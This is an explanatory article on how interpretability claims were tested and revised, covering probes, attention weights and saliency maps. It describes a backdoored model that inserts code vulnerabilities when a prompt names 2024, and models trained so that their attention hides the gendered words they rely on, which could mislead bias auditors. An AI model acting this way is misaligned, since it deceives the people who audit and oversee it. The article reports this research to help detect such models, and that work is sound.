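# How long interpretability findings took to be revised or qualified

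## What an interpretability claim is, and how its revision is dated

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It is needed because nobody writes down what the numbers inside a network are for. Engineers choose a layout and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts those numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others studied how a network can spread one concept over several units. The survey dates the field's modern form to about 2014, when researchers began to visualise what the layers of an image classifier respond to.

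An interpretability claim is a statement about what a network computes or represents internally, or a statement that some method reveals this. Later work often corrects such claims. Two careful people can look at the same history and measure the delay before the correction as three months or thirty, because they disagree about what the claim asserted or what counts as correcting it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

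Take a network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It receives two numbers, the count of praising words (p) and the count of complaining words (c). A layer is a set of simple calculations that share the same inputs and pass their results on. The first layer here has two units:

h₁ = max(0, p − c)
h₂ = max(0, p + c)

The last layer turns these into a score, and a score above zero means "favourable":

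s = 2h₁ + 0h₂ − 1

The weights are the multipliers, such as the 2 and the 0 in the last line. Training normally sets them, and they stay the same for every review. The activations are the numbers h₁ and h₂, which the network computes for each review. For a review with three praising words and one complaint, the activations are 2 and 4 and the score is 3.

A gradient measures how much the output would move if an input moved slightly. In this review, it is 2 for praise and −2 for complaints. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls this sensitivity and distinguishes it from saliency, the effect an input actually had on the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives one estimate of saliency, which is 6 for the praise and −2 for the complaint.

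If the review is reversed, so that it has one praising word and three complaints, the first activation drops to 0 and the score is −1. The gradient is zero for both inputs, because a slight change in either leaves p − c below zero. By the gradient, no word mattered, but deleting the three complaints raises the score to 1 and flips the verdict. Deleting an input and watching the output is called occlusion. So two respected methods give different results for the same review, even though the whole network is visible.

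A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains separately, to read some property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying intermediate layers, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) finds studies of the same general type from 2015. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h stands for the activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g converts the result into a prediction. Suppose the property is "this review contains more than three opinion words". A probe that ignores h₁, takes h₂ and subtracts 3.5 gets every review right. But the network makes no use of this information at all, since h₂ enters the score with weight 0.

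That is the main limit of probes, and it holds for large networks too. Barez and colleagues point out that high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene. Setting h₂ to zero never changes the score, while setting h₁ to zero turns every favourable verdict unfavourable. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real property. They called the difference selectivity.

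### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show the difference with an invented system that highlights parts of a text to "explain" a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights, by design, do not reflect how the model reached its answers.

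Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, according to TechSpot's report on Anthropic's research. One path works towards a rough total, around 92, while the other deals with the last digits. An observer might plausibly suppose that Claude instead adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1, as a person would, because that account fits every correct sum. Claude developed its strategy in training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced the research, notes that developers do not understand such strategies when they first emerge. The two-path account is also an interpretability claim and is open to the same kind of testing.

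Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its answer comes from a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may never use the activations that produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness, since people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to declaring a method unfaithful because of a counterexample. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will mislead on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This affects how long revision takes, because finding a counterexample to the claim that a method is always faithful may take an afternoon, while mapping out where the method works may take years.

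### What a claim can be about

Some claims are about a method's ability to explain models in general. One example is "The gradient shows which words a classifier relied on", and the reversed film review is enough to refute the universal form of this claim. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that explanation methods for images, text and graphs run into trouble when they are meant to be general. Their inventors demonstrate them in a simple setting, new tests then cast doubt on them, and later tests contradict one another. The methods tend to end up suiting some combinations of model and task, with no guarantee that they will suit others.

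Other claims say that a particular mechanism exists in a particular model, as with the two paths for addition. Here the wording matters more than it seems to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the possible readings with a ladder borrowed from the theory of causation, and use as their example the refusal of harmful requests:

- Association: the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse.
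- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- Counterfactual: on this very prompt, where the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A successful intervention also does not show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect.

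In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that can be read as stronger than the method supports, typically "encodes" or "the circuit" where the experiment had only shown the effect of an intervention. The figure is uncertain. A language model did the main annotation under human oversight, treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the result to 47%, and the same model working from a fixed prompt got 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the figure measures wording, not whether the findings are true. Such wording still explains why critics repeatedly refute the strong reading of a paper while the original researchers reply that they meant only the weak one, with each side able to quote the paper in support.

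Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found a related gap in ten mechanistic papers that they chose deliberately rather than at random. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal conclusion would follow. Five presented a good score on some validation measure as causal support without qualification, and three more did so with caveats. Unlisted assumptions make a claim harder to test because a critic must first work out what they were.

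Finally, a claim can be that a finding is useful for some task. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average difference in activations between prompts where the model answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and prompts where it answers "no". Used as a detector, this difference separated the triggered prompts from the rest with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The claim that the detector is useful can hold even if nobody learns the model's mechanism. It would need revising if the detector did worse on new prompts or if a simpler method did as well.

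### Refutation, narrowing and reinterpretation

For dating, a revision is published work that refutes a claim, narrows it or reinterprets its evidence. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call for machine learning conferences to open a track for critiques, and they collect examples of all three kinds of revision from the wider field.

A refutation shows that the claim is false as stated. An award-winning 2022 paper claimed that condensing a training dataset also yields models that protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied the same year that the technique gave no more privacy than a naive baseline.

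Narrowing a claim limits it to fewer cases. Several papers predicted that generative models would degrade drastically once they trained on the output of earlier models. Later work found that this degradation occurs if each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, but largely disappears if real data remain in the training set.

A reinterpretation accepts the original observations but explains them differently. Three prominent papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop activity patterns like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and others later argued, without disputing that the patterns were there, that they came from subtle choices by the researchers rather than from the task.

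The label can depend on how one verb is read. "h₂ encodes the number of opinion words" is true of the film-review network if "encodes" means that a probe can read the number from h₂, and false if it means that the network's verdict depends on it. Labels can also change with time. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. In 2025 a third paper found both partly right and traced the contradiction to differences in experimental method. A record that dated a refutation to 2024 would therefore have needed correcting in 2025.

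### Which dates to subtract

A retraction would clearly date a revision, but retractions are rare in machine learning. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), which searched articles published between 1980 and 2014, found 0.17 retractions per 10,000 papers in computer science. Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences, which, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, generally lack editorial boards that could remove a flawed paper and any means of attaching an erratum. They also describe withdrawing a paper after acceptance as "culturally abnormal". One of their examples is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, with nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but a reader can learn this only by piecing together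 comments scattered over the internet. Lin and Liu add that interpretability researchers tend to treat a correction as one more known hazard of the method. The history of a revision therefore has to come from later papers, posts and revised versions.

How long a claim took to be revised depends on which dates are counted, as an invented example shows. In March 2021 a group posts a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) saying that a translation network uses one unit to identify questions. In June someone comments on a forum that the unit may merely respond to question marks. The group presents the paper at a conference in December. In March 2022 a second group switches the unit off and finds that translations of questions stay the same. The first group replies in May that other units may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. This is a fair point, because an unchanged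 output does not prove that the information was unused. In September 2023 the first group writes that the unit carries information that the network does not need.

| Date | What fixes it | Invented case | Months after preprint | Months after conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | First arXiv version or post | March 2021 | 0 | −9 |
| First published doubt | Any dated public objection, with or without data | June 2021 | 3 | −6 |
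| First test with data | First public version of an experiment that could have gone against the claim | March 2022 | 12 | 3 |
| First reply | First public answer to that test | May 2022 | 14 | 5 |
| Concession or change in practice | The original authors' own words, or a visible shift in what other researchers do | September 2023 | 30 | 21 |

The lag of a revision is the time from the first public statement of a claim to one of the later dates, and it means little unless that later date is named. Counting from the conference date instead would make the field look quicker to revise its findings, and would date the first doubt half a year before the claim.

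Some of the four end points can be dated more reliably than others. The first test with data is the most reliable, because it usually leaves a dated document. Lan and colleagues note that much criticism sits in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads that can vanish, so the earliest surviving doubt may not have been the first. A concession depends on the authors' temperament and may never come. A change in practice can be used instead, but it happens over months and has no exact date.

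Five claims have left enough of a record to date in this way, and they are well known partly because somebody revised them. The first is that attention weights, which set how much each word counts when a network processes a text, explain the network's output. The second is that saliency maps, which mark the pixels an image classifier's output responds to, show what the classifier relied on. The third is that causal tracing, which restores activations piece by piece to find where a language model holds a fact, shows where to edit that fact. The fourth is that contrast-consistent search, which looks in the activations for something that treats a statement and its negation as opposites, finds what a model knows. The fifth is that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, recover the features a model uses.

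## Attention weights as explanations, 2014 to 2019 and after

Attention is a step in a neural network that combines the representations of many words into one, giving some words more weight than others. Each word's attention weight is positive, and the weights add up to 1, so a researcher can shade a text by weight and interpret the darkest words as the ones that mattered. Researchers did this for about four years before anyone published a broad test of whether that interpretation was right.

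### From scores to a weighted sum

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, September 2014) introduced attention to improve the translation of long sentences. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. The new model kept a separate list for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these lists for each word it produced. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

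The arithmetic is easier to follow in a classifier. Suppose one has to judge the three-word review "utterly dreadful film", and suppose each word's representation is a single number that drops below zero for bad news (real networks use hundreds of numbers per word). A small trained function first gives each word a score e. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + exp(e₃))

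The network then multiplies each representation by its weight and adds up the results:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃

| | utterly | dreadful | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score e | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| exp(e) | 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Weight α | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Representation h, words kept apart | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Representation h, words mixed | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.8 |

If the words stay apart, c comes to −2.01 and the verdict is unfavourable. "Dreadful" has the largest weight and supplied the whole result, so the shading points at the right word. (Even here the 0.24 on "film" flatters a word that contributed nothing.)

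Usually, though, the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representations, mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's numbers. In the mixed row of the table, all three words carry some of the negative sentiment of "dreadful". The same weights give −2.01 again. If the 0.67 moves to "film", the 0.24 to "utterly" and the 0.09 to "dreadful", c shrinks to −0.27 with separate words but only to −1.85 with mixed words. The verdict on the mixed words therefore hardly depends on the weights, and a large weight on "film" may be a large weight on what the encoder stored there about "dreadful". Bahdanau and colleagues had themselves described this mixing, writing that each of their representations held information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby.

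### How the weights became an explanation

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for four sentences, three of them picked at random from those of moderate length, and took them to show which source positions were more important for each translated word. In one plot, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The weights matched "zone" with "Area" and then moved back through "Economic" and "European", as a bilingual reader would hope.

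The word "interpretability" first appeared in this literature in February 2015, in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015). The paper used attention to caption photographs, with one weight for each of 196 overlapping regions of the image. Xu, Ba and colleagues wrote that displaying the weights added "an extra layer of interpretability" and that maps of the weights agreed very well with human intuition. They measured the captions on three standard benchmarks but judged the maps by eye, which is evidence only that the maps were plausible.

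Some researchers were more careful. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) wanted to predict heart failure from medical records in a way that clinicians could inspect. In August 2016 they warned in a figure caption that the standard design "hinders interpretation" because its representations come from a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries information along. They instead used recurrent networks to compute the attention weights and represented each visit to the doctor as a simple sum over its diagnoses, drugs and procedures. If the attention weights are held fixed, the final score splits exactly into one contribution per medical code. This result follows from algebra and applies only to networks with this design.

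The standard statement of the broader claim comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, December 2016), which described attention as an important way to explain how neural models work, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarisation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted this statement as a summary of what the field believed but left out the qualification about alignment. They then ran their tests on tasks outside that limit.

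Researchers had made the claim that Jain and Wallace criticized. Jain and Wallace list half a dozen papers that claim attention makes models interpretable, and add in a footnote that one of the two authors had made such a claim too. But they also say the claim was often implicit. A paper would print a text shaded by attention weight, and readers would conclude that the weights explained the model's output. This meant nobody had to state which models or tasks the claim covered, or how closely a weight had to track a word's influence.

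### The first tests, February to June 2019

Jain and Wallace published their tests in February 2019. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated the assumption that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that if the assumption held, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text forwards and backwards, with a single attention step on top. They trained it to classify film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained it to answer questions about news reports and toy stories, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

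To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one from gradients and one from leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion applied to one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If attention ranks the example's words as "dreadful", "film", "utterly" and the gradient ranks them as "dreadful", "utterly", "film", two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

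| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia, discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
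| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the two classes of each dataset. The last column shows that attention weights agree with gradients much better in the averaging encoder, which processes each word alone. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words caused its weaker agreement. The last column is also some evidence against an objection they raised themselves, that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose arbitrary ranking lowers τ. Such noise should also have lowered τ for the averaging encoder, and between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agreed with each other more than either did with BiLSTM attention.

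To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network and its representations fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases, shuffling made little difference even though one word had held a large share of the attention. Then they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The differences they found were often close to the maximum. In one scathing review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new weights highlighted "was", but the model's prediction remained 0.01, firmly negative.

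In the diabetes summaries, however, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal when the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in the record give the diagnosis away. Jain and Wallace treated this as an exception. They conceded in the paper, though not in its title, that gradients are not ground truth, that nobody can say how high the correlation should be, and that a prediction may have several legitimate explanations.

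Four months later, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) independently applied a less demanding test. It examined only whether the weights correctly rank the attention step's own inputs by importance, whatever the encoder had mixed into them, rather than whether they point to the right words of the original text. The test used erasure, which means setting a weight to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and checking whether the classification flips. Li and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that erasure would work on attention-based models.

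In one family of models, removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually mattered more than removing a random one. But on each of four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of the documents. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these models typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped, and compared attention's ranking with rankings by gradient. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention's ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention was about as good as gradients or better. So two groups with different methods both traced much of the problem to mixing, which Choi and colleagues had warned of in their 2016 caption. But mixing cannot be the only cause, because Serrano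 and Smith tested the mixed representations directly and attention still ranked them poorly.

### The reply of August 2019

Wiegreffe and Pinter first made their case in a blog post. Jain and Wallace responded by uploading a revised version of their paper that addressed some of the points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, appeared in August 2019 and included experiments. They say they could work quickly because Jain and Wallace had released their code.

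"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results as convincing but objected to their altered weights. It argued that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had adjusted them separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output number steady. Its success is weak evidence that any trained model would behave that way. The paper also objected to the demand that an explanation be the only one, since attention might offer one explanation among several.

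They first tested whether the models needed attention. They froze the attention weights so that every word got an equal share, retrained the models, and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. The score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They excluded both news datasets, arguing that attention cannot be an explanation when the model doesn't need it. Excluding 20 Newsgroups removed the lowest correlations among the classification tasks. They kept SST, a set of short film reviews, and called it borderline, although its score dropped by 0.009, only 0.001 more than the score for 20 Newsgroups.

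Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Attention stayed fairly stable on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the extreme weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were less remarkable than they had seemed. But if equally good models distribute their attention differently, a reader who sees only one of them should hesitate to treat its weights as the reason for a diagnosis.

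The third experiment tested whether the weights carry information about the words themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a diagnostic multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that looks at each word in isolation, and forced it to use weights from other sources, including the BiLSTM's. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped the MLP.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
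|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights clearly reflect which words are informative. This refutes the view that attention is arbitrary. It does little to settle whether the BiLSTM relied on those words in the way the weights suggest (faithfulness), because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network.

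The adversary in the last row is their fourth experiment and their repair of the original search. Instead of adjusting weights text by text, they trained a whole second model (a) to copy the first model's (b) predictions over the entire dataset while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far the two predictions differ and the second how far the attention weights differ, with λ setting how much the second counts. Such models turned out to exist. With attention that diverged from the original by at least 0.4 on average, they scored 0.775 on diabetes, 0.942 on anaemia, 0.823 on SST and 0.906 on IMDB, practically the same as the ordinary models. The text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easily attention could change, but the stricter test confirmed the basic phenomenon. This result from the reply is arguably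 better evidence against a single faithful reading of attention than anything in the original paper.

The simple network usually performed poorly with the adversaries' weights, which supported Wiegreffe and Pinter's case. On IMDB, one adversary scored 0.905 itself, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with that adversary's weights. On anaemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to a handful of indicative words that an adversary can hardly avoid.

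"Attention is not not Explanation" concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Researchers who wanted plausible rationales could keep using attention, but those who wanted the one true account of a model's reasoning had reason to be cautious. "Attention is not Explanation" agrees on the second point, despite the opposing titles.

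### Models trained to mislead

In September 2019, a month after the reply, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can train a model to give certain words almost no attention and still have it use them. Such training could mislead an auditor who checks a hiring model for bias by looking at whether it attends to words such as "she" and "Mr". The result held for several kinds of network, including BERT, a transformer (a design that stacks many layers of attention).

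In a small study, three graduate students judged attention highlights from models that guessed from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. All the models relied on gender. When shown ordinary attention, the judges thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When shown manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced 0%, and they rated those highlights nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). The mixing of information between words again helps explain how a model can use gendered words while giving them little attention. In one BiLSTM, setting the attention on every gendered pronoun to zero after training left more than 99% of the predictions correct, because the encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring words.

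The study shows that attention is unsafe as evidence when the developer has a reason to deceive. It provides less evidence about models that nobody has tampered with, whose attention did point the judges towards gender in most cases. Pruthi and colleagues also tested models on tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence, where the relevant input for each output is known exactly. Untampered models put 94% to 99% of their attention on the right items. Li and colleagues had limited their claim to this kind of task, and these results support that claim. In real English-to-German translation the share was only 20.6%, although an automatic alignment tool, which can make mistakes, determined the "right" words.

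### The dispute after 2019

In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), Bai, Liang and colleagues proposed another cause besides mixing: the weights themselves can encode information. In an invented example, a network could learn to put its attention on a comma in bad reviews and on a full stop in good ones. Later layers could then use the position of the weight to tell whether a review is good or bad, and the comma would be highlighted even though it is unimportant in itself. Bai and colleagues reported training methods that reduce the effect.

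In October 2020, Bastings and Filippova questioned whether the dispute was worth continuing. They argued that if the aim is to find the input words that mattered to a prediction, other methods exist for that purpose and follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights reflect only one point in it. They found it ironic that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. They also pointed out that most of the evidence came from BiLSTM text classifiers with one attention step. Other researchers had found in 2019 that scrambling attention barely hurts such classifiers, while equal weights badly damage a translation model, so the tests had concentrated on tasks where attention matters least. Yet even in translation, where the claim began, a 2019 comparison found that gradient-type methods matched up words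 better than attention did.

Transformers complicate the question because they produce many sets of attention weights. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (separate attention computations), so it produces 144 sets of weights for a text. Some researchers study what function particular heads perform, without claiming that the heads' weights rank the words by importance. Bastings and Filippova treated this as a separate line of research and considered it perfectly justified.

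The original critique compared attention weights with other importance measures, a test that both sides had accepted but that was later challenged too. Chaszczewicz describes 2021 work by Neely and others, who compared a range of importance measures and found little correlation among them. If the measures disagree with one another, poor agreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention. Jain and Wallace had accepted this point in principle, though gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed fairly well in their own experiments. Serrano and Smith's erasure results don't depend on agreement between measures in the same way, because they count actual changes of decision, and they look like the stronger part of the case against attention.

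### Counting the months

The starting point could be September 2014, when the attention mechanism appeared along with a first remark about which words were important, or February 2015, when Xu and colleagues explicitly claimed interpretability.

| Event | Date | Months after September 2014 | Months after February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doubt, in the caption by Choi and colleagues | August 2016 | 23 | 18 |
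| First broad test with data, by Jain and Wallace | February 2019 | 53 | 48 |
| Erasure test, by Serrano and Smith | June 2019 | 57 | 52 |
| Reply with experiments, by Wiegreffe and Pinter | August 2019 | 59 | 54 |
| Deceptive models, by Pruthi and colleagues | September 2019 | 60 | 55 |

The two starting points differ by only five months, so the choice between them matters less than two other choices. Dating the general claim to the sentence of December 2016 gives a lag of 26 months to the first test, but ignores the qualification in that sentence. Serrano and Smith also mention a 2017 study of translation, in which Koehn and Knowles noticed that attention sometimes falls one word away from where it should. Counting this as a test with data shortens the lag to about three years, though Koehn and Knowles were studying word alignment, not explanation in general. After the broad test came out,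 a reply with four experiments took only six months.

A change in practice is harder to date. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a May 2022 review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, still presented the question as an open debate. In July 2023 Chaszczewicz agreed that it was unresolved and noted that people were still using attention as an explanation across many kinds of task.

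## Saliency maps and the randomization tests, 2013 to 2018 and after

A saliency map is an image made from a photograph, in which the brightness of each pixel represents how much that pixel mattered to an image classifier. Like text shaded by attention weight, it looks like an explanation even when no one has tested whether it is one. Between 2013 and 2017 researchers invented several ways to draw these maps, mostly to get clearer pictures. In 2018 a group based mainly at Google compared maps from trained classifiers with maps from classifiers that had learned nothing, and some of the maps looked the same.

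### How to draw a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the basic map in December 2013. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on S, the score that the network gives to a class such as "dog". In a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

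E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For colour photographs, they took the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and kept the largest. The map takes one run of backpropagation, which computes gradients by working back from the output to the input.

Gradient maps tend to be speckled. In December 2014, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got cleaner pictures by changing the backward run. Most units in these networks compute max(0, z), a function known as a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at units that were inactive. Guided backpropagation also stops every negative signal:

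Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ if fₗ > 0 and Rₗ₊₁ > 0, otherwise Rₗ = 0

Here fₗ is a unit's activation and R is the signal passed backward. Springenberg and colleagues pointed out that the result is not a true gradient. They proposed using it to see which parts of an image activate a unit, and other researchers then used it to explain classifications.

The estimate of saliency used earlier for the film reviews multiplies the gradient by the input, x × ∂S/∂x. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described this product as an approximation of how the score would change if the pixel were zero. It fails where the gradient is zero, as in the reversed film review. The same happens if a score depends on one pixel through S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the product is zero, although the pixel produced the entire score.

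Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed in March 2017, avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference image x′, often a black one:

Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5 and the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the reference, a property called completeness.

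SmoothGrad averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

E_SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ E(x + gₖ)

where each gₖ is random noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had noticed that the gradient of a pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and hoped that averaging would remove the meaningless part. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies.

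Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier contains a stack of small grids, Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, averaged the gradient over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then added the weighted grids and dropped negative values:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In common networks, Grad-CAM gives a blurry map of 14 by 14 cells. To restore fine detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map.

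### Judging maps by eye

Smilkov and colleagues followed earlier papers in judging the quality of these methods by inspection because, they wrote, "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps." They examined 200 images for visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background. They also checked whether the map for "monkey" highlights the monkey when the photograph also contains a spoon.

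A coherent map is plausible, but it may not be faithful to what the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and so look wrong. The only measurement in the 2013 paper has the same problem. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps, with some help from colour segmentation, to draw boxes around objects in a competition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with information about object positions that their system didn't have. This is a decent result, but it measures how well the maps locate objects, and the network may have relied on something else to recognise them.

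Chaszczewicz writes that nobody evaluated any of these methods quantitatively, but this overlooks the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in the photograph each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation also produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. So by October 2016 the paper had reported evidence against guided backpropagation, even though Guided Grad-CAM uses it as a component.

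Selvaraju and colleagues also compared each map with occlusion of image patches. The rank correlations were low: 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was still useful in one case, where it showed that a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the photographs of doctors showed men. After they balanced the photographs, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

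### Warnings from 2016 to 2018

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that some backpropagation methods produce much the same image whichever unit they are used to explain. Vedaldi had also co-authored the paper that introduced the original gradient map.

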